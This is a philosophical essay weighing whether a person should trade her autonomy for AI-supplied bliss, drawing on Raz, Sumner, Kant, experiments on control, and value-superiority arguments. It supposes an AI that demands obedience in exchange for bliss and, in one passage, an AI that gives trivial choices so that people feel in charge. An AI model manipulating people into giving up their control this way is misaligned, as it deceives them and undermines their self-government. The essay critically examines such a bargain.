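Even without a superintelligence, people may not be very good judges of how to get what they want. A woman who hopes to live to ninety but smokes forty cigarettes a day is undermining her own goal. The philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that psychologists have found such mistakes to be common and predictable, and that governments should sometimes prevent them by law. She would ban cigarettes, for example, rather than just print warnings on the packets.

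Conly accepts such a law only if it helps people reach goals they already have, it works, and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including people's frustration at losing a choice. She doesn't think such laws are insulting, because everyone makes these mistakes, including legislators, and respecting people doesn't require pretending they are more rational than they are.

A superintelligence could meet these conditions far more often than a government can. A law has to treat all smokers alike, whereas an AI could pick out the few who would be better off smoking. So Conly's argument supports an AI that hides Anna's cigarettes, and perhaps one that chooses her pension. It gives much less support to the bliss offer, because sorting gravel doesn't help Anna reach her goals, and in the thorough version of the offer the AI replaces her goals with its own.

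A defender could reply that Anna's main goal is to feel wonderful, and that obeying is the best way to reach it. But then Conly's reasoning might justify forcing the bargain on her, just as it justifies banning cigarettes, even though the offer was supposed to leave her free to refuse.

### Autonomy as part of a good life

Joseph Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is one of the best-known defences of the view that autonomy is part of a good life, whatever else it leads to. According to the philosopher Ben Colburn, Raz sees autonomy as an ideal of self-creation, in which people are part authors of their own lives. They are only part authors because nobody chooses their parents or their first language. Raz thinks this requires the mental abilities to make plans, enough worthwhile options, and independence from other people's wills.

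To show why options matter, Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive. He can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but nothing more important. Anna would be in a similar position sorting gravel, where she might choose which pile to start with. She would have more interesting decisions to make at the children's hospital, but she would still lack independence, because she would be there only until the AI sent her somewhere else.

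Raz also holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. A man who freely devotes his life to swindling pensioners gains nothing from having chosen it himself. So Raz doesn't have to say that any life Anna chose would be better than any life the AI chose for her. If she would have used her freedom for something vile, she loses nothing of value by giving it up.

James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) lists autonomy among the things that make a life good, along with enjoyment, understanding, accomplishment and deep personal relationships. Griffin writes that he would want to remain his own master even if a personal despot could give him better experiences than he gave himself, at least as long as the despot's record was not much better than his own. The AI's record would be far better, so the example leaves open whether he would refuse the bliss offer. On his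 view, Anna would lose something by accepting, but she might gain more.

Neither of them explains what Clara loses if the AI tells her to become a nurse and she would have chosen nursing anyway. The philosopher Thomas Hurka tries to explain this in *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987). He starts from the idea that it is good to be an agent, someone who deliberately makes a difference to the world. When Ruth chose nursing over teaching, she determined both that she would be a nurse and that she would not be a teacher. Clara determined only the first, because the AI had already ruled out teaching. Hurka thinks this is why choosing a life from several good options is better than getting the same life as the only option, even if none of the other options is better.

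One objection to this view is that rejecting many options can be trivial. A shopper who chooses one of three hundred breakfast cereals rejects 299 others, but she achieves little by doing so. Hurka can reply that the important choices are between lives that differ in ways worth caring about. A harder problem is that Clara also makes a decision whenever she gets an order, as long as the AI leaves her able to refuse. She brings it about that she obeys and that she does not refuse. She is still an agent, but one who keeps making the same choice.

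These philosophers all think autonomy does more for Anna than protect her from other people's bad choices, so on their views she loses something even if the AI chooses perfectly. A hedonist can object that they haven't explained why it is good to be an author or an agent. The philosophers can reply that the hedonist can't explain why pleasure is good either. That reply is fair, but hardly anyone denies that pleasure is good, while many people doubt that being the author of your own life matters when someone else would make better choices for you.

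### Societies built around choice

Raz didn't think everyone needed autonomy. He believed there had been decent societies in which custom decided what work people did and parents arranged their marriages, and people still spent their lives on worthwhile things. But he thought autonomy was essential for people who live in an "autonomy-supporting environment", where the main activities and relationships are built around choice. In a modern city, for example, employers ask applicants why they want the job, and a man would be hurt to learn that his girlfriend was with him only because someone had told her to be. A person who never makes choices will do badly there.

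So Anna may lose more by accepting the bargain if she is the only one who does. Her friends talk about changing jobs or leaving their husbands, and when they ask what she plans to do next year, she has to answer that the AI hasn't told her yet. If everyone accepts, then after a couple of generations people will no longer live in a society built around choice, and by Raz's argument they will have little reason to regret their obedience. Universal acceptance may be impossible to reverse, but if the AI stays good, each person may lose less by obeying when everyone else obeys too.

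This doesn't show that it would be good to turn a society built around choice into one that isn't. People who had grown up making their own decisions would have to live through the change, and on Raz's view they would lose something important. Custom also leaves more room for people's own judgement than a superintelligence might. An AI could give a potter orders about every pot, whereas a young man who has to become a potter like his father can still decide which pots to make and how to get on with his wife, and over the years he may even help change the custom.

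Others besides Raz doubt that autonomy matters equally to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that any attempt to say exactly what autonomy requires makes people question whether it is an unqualified value for everybody. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics call autonomy a bad ideal because it overlooks people's relationships and their dependence on each other. Its defenders mostly reply that people can decide their own course and still have close ties to others. If Anna moved home to look after her sick sister, she would give up much of her independence but still be acting autonomously, unless she moved only because the AI told her to.

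### Autonomy as a condition on happiness

The philosopher L. W. Sumner gives autonomy a different role in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), where he argues that a person's happiness counts towards her welfare only if it is informed and autonomous. He agrees with hedonists that how well her life goes depends on how it seems to her. But he thinks happiness involves more than pleasure, because a happy person also judges that her life is going well by her own standards. A wife's happiness may count for less if it depends on not knowing that her husband despises her, or if she is satisfied only because a lifetime of indoctrination has taught her to expect very little.

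In the mild version of the offer, Anna's bliss could pass this test, because the AI has told her the truth and she still judges her life by the standards she had before. But if she felt ecstatic all afternoon and still thought that sorting gravel was a waste of her life, Sumner would not call her fully happy. In the thorough version, the AI has rewritten her standards, so on most theories of when a desire is a person's own, her satisfaction isn't autonomous. It would then do little or nothing for her welfare, however intense it was.

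Very roughly, Sumner therefore multiplies Anna's happiness by her autonomy, while Griffin adds the two, though neither of them puts it this way. If she has no autonomy, Griffin can say that more happiness still makes her better off, but on Sumner's view doubling her happiness makes her no better off.

Sumner's test requires Anna to judge her life autonomously, but not to run it herself. A nun who obeys the abbess all day may have thought hard about what she wants from life and decided that she has it, in which case her happiness counts in full. If Clara judges her life in the same way, she may be as well off as Ruth, though Clara has never made a major decision for herself. So Sumner objects to rewriting people's standards, but not to obedience in general.

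There is also a problem with discounting happiness completely. A baby laughing in the bath seems to be doing well, even though it has no standards for judging its life. And if Anna got a toothache after the AI had rewritten her values, the pain would be just as bad for her as before. Sumner could reply that his test applies only to people's judgements about their lives, and that a toothache hurts whatever anyone judges. But then the pleasant feeling of Anna's bliss should also be good for her, whatever she judges. It is more plausible that manipulation reduces the value of her happiness than that it removes all of that value.

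### Autonomy as a status

A surgeon must not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would save her life. The paper *Autonomy sanity and moral theory* describes protecting people from interference, even for their own good, as one of autonomy's main roles in ethics. It also explains why philosophers would like to tell whether someone is autonomous without making value judgements about her. Otherwise, critics of the bliss offer could say that Anna isn't autonomous because no sensible person would choose to obey, which assumes what they are trying to prove.

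The view that people have such a status owes most to Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something above all price has dignity. He thought people have dignity because they can act on moral principles they give themselves, and he called this autonomy. This idea is narrower than running one's own life, and it has little to do with a choice like Ruth's decision to move to Norway for a man. But Kant also thought people must be free to look for happiness in their own way, and in a 1793 essay he called a government that treats its subjects like children the greatest despotism imaginable.

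This status doesn't depend on how well anyone chooses. If Anna turns the offer down, the AI has no right to give her bliss anyway, however much she would enjoy it. But if she validly accepts, the AI is carrying out her decision. So a right against interference protects her from having bliss forced on her but gives her no reason to refuse it.

Kant's view gives us such a reason only if Anna must respect her own status too. Kant thought that people have duties to themselves, including a duty not to be servile, and Hill relies on this idea to criticise the deferential wife. But someone who is owed money can cancel the debt, so if Anna owes it to herself to stay independent, she can presumably release herself from that duty. Kant would answer that she owes it to the humanity in her, which isn't hers to give away. People who think that Anna's life belongs to her will find this hard to accept.

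The philosopher David Velleman argues for a similar conclusion in his essays on suicide and assisted dying. He thinks that adding up benefits and burdens is an inadequate way to decide when the value of the person is at stake. His reason, roughly, is that people care about what is good for someone because they care about her. Sacrificing Anna for the sake of her own happiness would then mean sacrificing the reason her happiness matters.

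This argument fits suicide better than obedience. Anna is still alive after accepting the offer, and in the mild version she can think, love her sister and argue with her friends about films. She has given up control of her life, but not obviously herself. The argument is stronger against the thorough version, where every wish she has may come from the AI. Even then, she can feel and reason, and someone who cares about her will presumably still want her to be happy.

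Velleman also thinks that control over one's own death is a burden. If nobody may choose to die, nobody has to explain why they are still alive. Once dying becomes an option, an old woman who needs a lot of care may feel she has to justify staying alive. The bliss offer could put Anna in the same position. Before the AI spoke to her, nobody asked why she put up with her bad moods. If she refuses, she has chosen every one of them over bliss, and her sister may ask why she insists on being miserable. Anna may therefore be slightly worse off just because she received the offer, even though the AI keeps its promise to leave her alone.

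### What people pay to stay in control

Economists have tried to measure how much people care about control. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet on whether they would answer a quiz question correctly or on whether a partner would answer a different one correctly. Either bet paid the same amount if the answer was right. If participants had tried to win as much as possible, given their own estimates of the chances, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of decisions, but they did so in 64.9 per cent. On average, they were willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings to keep control.

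The experimenters had to distinguish a wish for control from overconfidence. According to the 2012 working version of the paper by Owens and colleagues, participants looked at each question for fifteen seconds and estimated the chance of a correct answer before they knew they would be betting. The prize was $20. Suppose a woman gave herself a 60 per cent chance and her partner a 70 per cent chance. By her own estimates, a bet on herself was worth $12 and a bet on her partner $14. If she still bet on herself, she gave up $2 in expected winnings, and overconfidence couldn't explain her choice because her estimate already included any overconfidence.

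The average premium people would pay for control was small, between $0.62 and $1.19, and participants differed widely. More than a quarter were willing to pay for control, but the most common amount was zero, and some would pay to avoid it. Telling participants more about their partners made little difference, so they don't seem to have bet on themselves just because their partners were unknown.

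*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) studied the right to decide more directly than the experiment on betting on oneself, in which participants chose the bet in either case. Participants could keep the right to make a decision that affected their earnings or hand it to someone else. The experimenters found the point at which each participant thought the two options were equally good. They then offered each option's payoffs, at the same odds, as a lottery with nothing to decide. Someone who cared only about the payoffs would have valued the two lotteries equally. The large majority of participants put a higher value on the lottery that matched handing over the decision, so they must have been giving up some of that value in order to decide for themselves.

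These results show that many people want control for more than the money it brings, but not that control is good in itself in the philosophical sense. A hedonist can say that people enjoy being in charge and pay for that enjoyment, as they would for a cinema ticket. The AI could give Anna the same enjoyment, or something far better, without giving her control. Or, as Silverstein might say, the wish for control may be a habit that has outlived its usefulness.

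Very little control may be enough to satisfy people's wish for it. *Don't patronize me!*, an experiment on people's preference for being the author of a result, cites a finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people refuse to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can slightly influence the prediction. An AI could exploit this by letting Anna choose the colour of her gravel buckets. If she then felt in charge, that would satisfy her wish for control, but she would be hardly any closer to governing her own life.

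Mill thought that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. If he was right, the experiments are some evidence that control is worth having for its own sake. But people can want things that aren't worth wanting, and can fail to want things that are. The deferential wife would presumably pay nothing to make her own decisions, but she may still have reason to make them. Also, no one in these experiments had to choose between control and lifelong bliss, and someone who gives up a dollar to bet on herself in a quiz might still give up control of her whole life for +100.

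### Evidence from whole countries

There is also evidence that people feel better in societies that give them more freedom to run their own lives. *What Is More Important for National Well-Being* (Fischer and Boer, 2011) combined earlier studies of 420,599 people in 63 countries and compared their levels of distress, anxiety and burnout with how rich and how individualistic each country was. Rich countries tend to be individualistic, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters. When Fischer and Boer considered both at once, people in more individualistic countries had fewer of these problems, and wealth made no reliable difference beyond that.

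Their general measure of distress ran from 0 to 1, and the effect on it was fairly modest. The average was about 0.17, and a country one point higher on their standardised index of individualism scored about 0.03 lower. Among the more collectivist societies, however, greater individualism went with more distress, and among the most individualistic ones the benefits levelled off.

Fischer and Boer conclude that autonomy does more for well-being than money does, but they measured how individualist countries are, not how much autonomy each person has. A woman in an individualist country such as Sweden may still have a husband who decides everything for her. The scores for individualism and for distress also came from different studies with different participants. Fischer and Boer admit that they can't tell which aspect of individualism helps people, although they think it is autonomy.

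Even perfect data of this kind wouldn't settle whether Anna should accept. Suppose researchers proved that having more control over their lives always makes people less anxious. Most people would then have an excellent reason to want control, but the AI has promised Anna that she will feel wonderful without it, so the finding would give her no reason to refuse.

To find out whether Anna was missing anything, researchers would have to measure something besides how she felt. They could count how many important decisions she made for herself, and she would score very low. But to treat that score as a sign of low well-being, they would first have to assume that making such decisions is part of a good life, which is what Raz and the hedonist disagree about.

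## Whether enough bliss could outweigh autonomy

If Raz is right, making her own decisions is part of a good life for Anna, so she loses something by accepting the offer. But people often accept a loss for something better, as new parents do when they give up sleep. Whether bliss could be worth the loss depends on how the values of bliss and autonomy combine.

### Five ways to combine the two goods

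Anna could lead one of two lives. In the free life, she runs her own affairs and has moderate pleasure. In the subservient life, she has far more pleasure but hardly any say. Let *p* be the amount of pleasure in a life and *a* the amount of autonomy on a scale from 0 to 10. The free life has *p* = 10 and *a* = 8, and the subservient life has *p* = 90 and *a* = 1. The numbers here are illustrative. Nobody knows how to measure either good this way, and the pleasure points don't correspond to Pearce's scale.

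| How the goods combine | Formula | Free life | Subservient life | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | *p* + 10*a* | 90 | 100 | Subservient life is better |
| Lexical priority for autonomy | Compare *a*, and use *p* only to break ties | 8 | 1 | Free life is better |
| Ceiling on bliss | 10*a* + 100*p*/(*p* + 10) | 130 | 100 | Free life is better |
| Bliss in proportion to autonomy | *p* × *a*/10 | 8 | 9 | Subservient life is slightly better |
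| Duty that nobody weighs | Rule out any life that breaks the duty, then compare the rest | Allowed | Ruled out | Anna must choose the free life |

Someone who adds the two goods can still care a great deal about autonomy. If each point of autonomy is worth 20 instead of 10, the free life scores higher, 170 to 110. But the obedient life scores higher if the AI raises Anna's pleasure above 150. As long as autonomy has some finite value, some amount of pleasure outweighs it, and a superintelligence might be able to supply that amount.

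If autonomy has lexical priority over pleasure, pleasure matters only when comparing lives with exactly the same amount of autonomy, just as the second letters of words affect their order in a dictionary only when the first letters match. No amount of bliss from the AI could then make the obedient life better than the free one.

With a ceiling, each extra point of pleasure adds less value than the last, and pleasure always contributes less than 100. The subservient life therefore can't be worth more than 110, however blissful it is. It can still be worth more than the free life, though. If a point of autonomy is worth only 5, the subservient life is worth 95 and the free life 90.

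The fourth formula is a crude version of Sumner's view that happiness must be autonomous to count. It can still favour bliss over freedom, because even a tenth of an enormous pleasure is a lot. Bliss becomes worthless only if Anna has no autonomy at all, so an AI could make the blissful life score higher than the free one by leaving her a little autonomy and giving her enough pleasure.

The duty in the last row could be Kant's duty not to be servile. Someone who accepts this duty can agree that the subservient life would be better for Anna and still think it wrong of her to choose it, whereas someone who gives autonomy lexical priority thinks that life would be worse for her. Lexical priority also implies that Anna should live in misery to gain a tiny bit more autonomy, but if she isn't servile, the duty doesn't require that trade.

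### Competent judges

Mill proposed a test for whether one kind of pleasure, such as that of poetry, outranks any amount of another, such as that of food. He suggested asking people who know both. The first is higher in quality if they would not give it up for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of" (quoted in Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015, *Value Superiority*). The same test might work for autonomy and bliss.

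Suitable judges are hard to find. People who have turned the offer down have never felt anything like +100, and those who have accepted it know both lives, but the AI may have changed what they want. The best judges would be people who served for a year and then went back to their old moods and desires. If nine hundred out of a thousand refused to serve again, despite the strong pull of remembered bliss, that would be impressive evidence for autonomy. If that many went back instead, we would have to ask whether they judged that life to be better or just craved it.

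Even nine hundred refusals would show only that these people rank their freedom above the amount of bliss they had, while lexical priority requires them to refuse every amount. Mill's wording doesn't go that far, because it covers only the pleasure that human nature is capable of, and the AI may be able to change human nature.

It isn't clear that Mill believed in lexical priority. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that people can trade quality against quantity, as they do with wine. Someone might prefer one glass of a superb claret to two glasses of an ordinary one, but not to a whole cellar of the ordinary one. Riley (2008), in *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part I*, thinks that a hedonist can rank one pleasure above every amount of another only by treating the first as infinitely better.

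### Haydn and the oyster

In *Mill on Utilitarianism*, Crisp (1997) imagines an angel who offers a choice between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who writes wonderful music, is cheerful and popular, and dies at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster, which has only mild sensual pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the chooser asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the chooser likes.

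If pleasure simply adds up, the oyster's life must be better than Haydn's once it is long enough. Most people would presumably choose Haydn's anyway. This suggests that some goods outrank any amount of mild pleasure, but it doesn't show that autonomy is one of them, because the oyster also lacks music, friends and knowledge, all of which Anna could have at the children's hospital.

The other difference is that Anna's pleasure would be intense, not mild. Parfit compared a hundred years of extremely high quality, which he called the Century of Ecstasy, with a Drab Eternity in which the only good things are potatoes and muzak. He thought the Century of Ecstasy would be better for him than any amount of the drab life. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that even someone who thinks pleasures differ only in strength and duration can count intense pleasure as a higher kind of good than faint pleasure.

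That helps the AI's case, because if life at +70 would be as far above ordinary life as Pearce thinks, a defender of the offer can say that Anna's present life corresponds to the oyster's. A critic has to argue in reply that autonomy in particular outranks pleasure, and people's preference for Haydn doesn't support that claim.

### A series of small surrenders

It is more plausible that *enough* autonomy outranks any amount of bliss than that even a little does. Hardly anyone holds the second view. Anna would surely let the AI choose her lunch in return for a year without a bad day. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish the two views as weak and strong superiority. One good is weakly superior to another if some number of units of it is better than any number of units of the other, and strongly superior if a single unit is.

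They prove a result that is awkward for both views. They assume that people can rank any two things, and that if one thing is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. In any series whose first thing is weakly superior to its last, at least one thing must then be weakly superior to the next, however small the steps are.

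Suppose the AI takes over Anna's life gradually. It starts by choosing her lunch, then her clothes, then her shifts, and after a thousand steps it decides everything. At every step it gives her more bliss. If enough free years are better than any number of completely obedient ones, then at some point in the sequence, enough years at one stage must be better than any number at the next. The only choice she loses between those two stages may be which shoes to wear.

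Suppose Anna gives up her autonomy to the AI in small steps. If the AI could always give her enough bliss to make up for the next step, then by the last step it would have given her enough to make up for all of them. So if no amount of bliss could make up for losing all her autonomy, there is at least one small step that no amount of bliss could make up for.

Under the ceiling formula, the free life is worth 130. If Anna gives up one point of autonomy, she loses 10 points of value, and the AI can make up for this by raising her pleasure from 10 to 15. For the next three points, it has to raise her pleasure to about 23, then 40, then 90. At the fifth step, from 4 points of autonomy to 3, she again loses 10 points of value, but no amount of extra pleasure can add enough value to make up for it. If the AI raised her pleasure to 1,000, her life would be worth only about one point less than the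 free life, so she could easily make this bad trade without noticing.

Strong superiority has a stranger result, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show depends on a principle called Independence. This principle implies that replacing part of a life with something at least as good never makes the whole life worse. If Independence is true, and a single free year is better than any number of obedient ones, then there are two neighbouring stages where one year at the earlier stage is better than a million years at the later one. This is hard to believe when the two stages differ only in a choice about shoes.

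In *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, Cato (2026) proves that people who accept this principle can't avoid the problem by adopting the weaker view. Suppose one free year is no better than fifty blissful, obedient ones. Take a life of a hundred free years and replace them one at a time, each with fifty obedient years. No replacement makes the life worse, so a hundred free years are no better than five thousand obedient ones. The same argument works for any number of free years, so if one free year doesn't outrank every amount of obedient bliss, no number of them does.

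Anyone who thinks that a lot of autonomy outranks bliss but a little does not must therefore reject the principle. Rejecting it seems reasonable for human lives, because the value of a year often depends on the other years. The last year of medical school is worth much more to someone who has done the earlier ones.

Without the principle, modest steps can add up to a big difference. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an artificial example of three objects worth 5, 3 and 2, in which each further copy of an object adds half as much value as the copy before. Enough copies of the third object are worth more than one copy of the second, and enough copies of the second are worth more than one copy of the first. But any number of copies of the third are worth less than 4 in total, and so less than one copy of the first.

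In their earlier paper, *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz admit that they can't agree on what to conclude. One option is to deny that one good can outrank every amount of another when small steps connect the two. The other is to accept that a good can be weakly superior to one that is only slightly worse.

A critic of the offer could reasonably argue that losing the right to leave is different from the other steps, because until then Anna can take back everything she has given up. But the AI could divide this step too, by asking for a day's notice before she leaves, then a week's, then a year's, until the notice period is longer than she has left to live. If Anna believes that no amount of bliss could make up for losing all her autonomy, she should decide in advance where to stop, since each request will look much like the last.

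### Tiny risks

Lexical priority also has trouble with small risks. If Anna drives to the beach, she might run a one in ten million risk of a crash that leaves her permanently unable to make decisions. If autonomy has absolute priority over pleasure, no amount of fun at the beach can justify the trip. She would also have to accept forty years of misery in return for an equally tiny reduction in her risk of severe dementia.

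Calling autonomy infinitely valuable doesn't help. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that, if we calculate expected value in the usual way, any chance of getting something infinitely valuable is itself infinitely valuable. A 1 per cent chance of staying free would then be worth as much as a 99 per cent chance.

If Anna ignores every risk smaller than, say, one in a million, those risks can still add up. A risk of one in a million every day for forty years comes to about 1.5 per cent in total, which is too high to ignore if nothing can make up for losing her autonomy.

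The American philosopher Larry Temkin has discussed a similar conflict, between two ideas that both seem obvious. The first is that the chance of a small gain never justifies even a tiny risk of a huge loss. The second is that people may take small enough risks when less is at stake. Temkin argued that these ideas are inconsistent, given two standard principles about ranking. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, find a fatal mistake in his proof but say that a better one exists. So we may have to give up the first idea.

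Limiting how much bliss can be worth avoids the problem. In the worked example, all of Anna's autonomy is worth 80 points, so a one in ten million risk of losing it lowers her expected total by 0.000008 points, which is less than a day at the beach is worth. She can take ordinary risks for ordinary pleasures and still say that no amount of bliss would make up for losing all her autonomy.

### Very long lives and simple addition

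Simple addition works for small steps and small risks, but it has other problems. The Cambridge philosopher John McTaggart described one in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927). He imagined a creature with very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. If it lived long enough, he argued, its life would be worth more than a million years of a life full of knowledge, love and intense pleasure. He expected some moralists to find this repugnant, but he thought it was true.

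Suppose a free and very happy century is worth 100 points a year, or 10,000 in all, and a year of barely pleasant gravel sorting under orders is worth a hundredth of a point. A million years of gravel sorting would also be worth 10,000 points. So if the two goods simply add up, the AI could offer Anna enough years of gravel sorting instead of bliss. Anyone who would accept the bliss but refuse the gravel sorting, however long it lasted, doesn't really believe that the goods simply add up.

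Defenders of addition may reply that nobody can imagine a million years. People probably picture something like a wet afternoon that never ends and reject it as boring, though the example rules out boredom. The reply is fair, but it also makes it harder to trust people who feel sure that +100 would be worth any sacrifice, because nobody can imagine +100 either.

Another problem is that the value of each good seems to depend on how much of the other a person has. In an appendix to *Millian Superiorities*, John Broome and Rabinowicz note that food may matter more than any amount of entertainment to someone who is starving, and the reverse may be true for someone with a full larder. Similarly, autonomy might matter more than further pleasure to someone who is already fairly happy, but not to someone in agony. A formula that gives each point of autonomy the same value in every life can't account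 for this.

### Whether no reward could compensate

Krook rejects such trade-offs. He calls the loss of autonomy "a harm for which no reward can adequately compensate". He first lists this as an assumption and then argues for it.

His main argument is that the slaves whose owners called them happy can't have been truly happy without their freedom. If that is right, they never had the happiness that was supposed to make up for their lost freedom, so we can't tell from their case whether real happiness would have been enough.

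His argument from Britney Spears has the same gap, since her conservatorship made her miserable. Krook does say that better careers and love lives from an AI would not be worth the loss of freedom, but he writes only that the loss "appears to negate the benefits being offered". Better careers are also a much smaller benefit than the one Anna would get.

Krook adds that people without autonomy would find their lives had lost any coherent subjective meaning. Pearce thinks the opposite is more likely, at least for people in bliss. In an interview, *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Pearce and Raal, 2025), he says that depression drains life of meaning and that more pleasant experiences seem more meaningful. Krook could reply that a life can seem meaningful without being so, but then he would need to explain what meaning is and why obedience destroys it.

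Elsewhere Krook only warns people not to give up freedoms for material benefits "without a significant consideration of the costs". This is good advice, but it would be odd if no benefit could ever be large enough to outweigh them, because then there would be nothing to consider.

The most plausible version of his claim is that no reward could compensate for losing *all* of one's autonomy. This fits the gradual process he describes, in which people let algorithms choose their music, then their dates and then their careers, until they reach a "tipping point". But it also commits him to the view that the process includes a small step no reward could compensate for, and he doesn't say which step that is. His examples are good evidence that autonomy is worth a great deal and that captives who seem happy may not be, but they don't show that no reward could outweigh autonomy.

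### When the alternative is agony

So far Anna's life without the AI has been reasonably pleasant. For twelve years Maria, who is the same age, has had a nerve disease that gives her burning pain for most of every day. No treatment has worked, and doctors expect her to live another forty years. The AI offers her the same bargain.

If anyone should accept, Maria should. Pain has already taken much of her autonomy, since she can't plan a week ahead or concentrate long enough to do her job. Suppose her present life has 3 points of autonomy and −100 of pleasure. By simple addition it is worth −70, compared with 100 for the subservient life. Someone who thinks the value of bliss has a limit can agree that she should accept, because that doesn't imply a limit on how bad pain can be.

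The other views handle this case badly. If autonomy has lexical priority, Maria must choose forty more years of agony because her autonomy would be 3 rather than 1. Someone who believes in a duty never to be servile must also tell her to refuse, unless the duty has an exception for desperate people. The proportional formula gives the right answer but for a bad reason. Her present life scores −30, and if the AI reduced her autonomy to 1 without easing her pain, the score would improve to −10. Losing freedom doesn't make her pain hurt less, so the formula can't be right about suffering, even if it is right about happiness.

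Pearce's ethics supports Maria even more strongly. He is a negative utilitarian, meaning he cares above all about reducing suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview marking thirty years of his manifesto of that name, he says that all that matters ethically is preventing experiences below hedonic zero, the neutral point on his scale. Happiness only breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. This ranking also uses lexical priority, but it puts reducing suffering first and leaves out autonomy.

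If this principle is applied strictly, Anna should accept too. Pearce wants to eliminate boredom, disappointment and even the slightest regret, all of which are common in Anna's life. Unless her obedience made other people suffer, she should give up her autonomy even to avoid minor discomforts such as dull meetings. Few people who sympathise with Maria would accept that conclusion.

Pearce himself discusses the best-known objections to negative utilitarianism. One concerns a blissful civilisation in which one person will some day prick a finger. If only suffering matters, it seems better to destroy everyone painlessly than to allow the pinprick. Pearce replies that the prospect of destruction would distress people far more than a pinprick would, so a negative utilitarian should allow the pinprick. But if the end came without warning, nobody would be distressed, and his principle would favour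 it. He accepts something close to this, since he says he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering, though in practice he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life.

Pearce thinks that anyone in agony can tell directly that agony is bad. But then it seems that anyone in bliss can tell directly that bliss is good, which he calls a critical challenge for negative utilitarians. He answers with cases like Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a delightful city whose happiness depends on the torment of one child. Pearce would walk away from Omelas, and so would many others. But the child suffers for other people's pleasure, whereas Maria would be giving up something of her own to relieve her own pain. Someone can refuse to sacrifice a child and still believe that pleasure sometimes makes up for pain within a single life.

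A more moderate view gives priority only to severe suffering. The philosopher Simon Knutsson distinguishes the claim that any amount of one bad thing is worse than any amount of another from the claim that some amount of the first is worse than any amount of the second. On the second kind of view, enough agony could be worse than any amount of subservience, though a pinprick is not. Maria should then accept, and Anna needn't give up her freedom to avoid meetings. But agony and a pinprick are connected by a series of pains, each slightly milder than the last, so people who take this view face the same puzzle about small steps as people who give priority to autonomy.

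Maria doesn't need to settle any of this to have a good reason to accept, because forty years of burning pain is bad enough on almost any view. But this is a reason to want relief, which would take her only from agony to zero. If a drug could do that without the AI, she would be in much the same position as Anna.

### Bliss without obedience

The worked example leaves out a third life, in which Anna has the bliss and keeps her freedom. With 90 points of pleasure and 8 of autonomy, this life is worth 170 both by simple addition and with the ceiling. By the proportional formula it is worth 72, compared with 9 for the subservient life. Lexical priority also favours it, because it has as much autonomy as the ordinary free life and more pleasure. It also breaks no duty against servility. So people who disagree about how to weigh autonomy against bliss can agree that this life is the best of the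 three.

It is also the life Pearce has in mind. He thinks a better mood would not change people's values, so obedience is a condition the AI has added. The pleasantness of bliss does nothing to justify that condition.

The AI might say that making people blissful takes a lot of work. That would justify asking for something in return, but what it asks for should usually bear some relation to the amount of work. If it takes the AI a thousand hours to make Anna blissful, it could ask her to sort gravel for a thousand hours and then let her go. Or the AI might say that it is afraid people will attack it. Then it could ask Anna to promise not to interfere with it, which would leave her free to decide where to live and whom to marry. It might also say that people in bliss could hurt themselves, as Jo Cameron did on her oven. That would justify warning Anna when something is burning, but not sending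 her to Norway.

The AI could also say that it owes Anna nothing and may set whatever terms it likes. This may be true if she is healthy, just as a millionaire may offer a stranger a house on condition that he wears a silly hat for life. But it shows at most that the AI has a right to demand obedience, not that it has a good reason to want it. The defence is much weaker in Maria's case, since the AI arguably ought to relieve her pain without conditions.

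None of this means Anna or Maria should refuse. If the AI won't offer bliss without obedience, the third life isn't available, and they still have to choose between the other two. A man lost in the desert may rightly resent a trader who charges a thousand pounds for a bottle of water, and still be wise to pay. But he should first ask whether the trader will take less, and whether anyone else is coming. Anna can wait for the answers, and perhaps for Pearce's biotechnology, but Maria would be in pain for as long as she waited.
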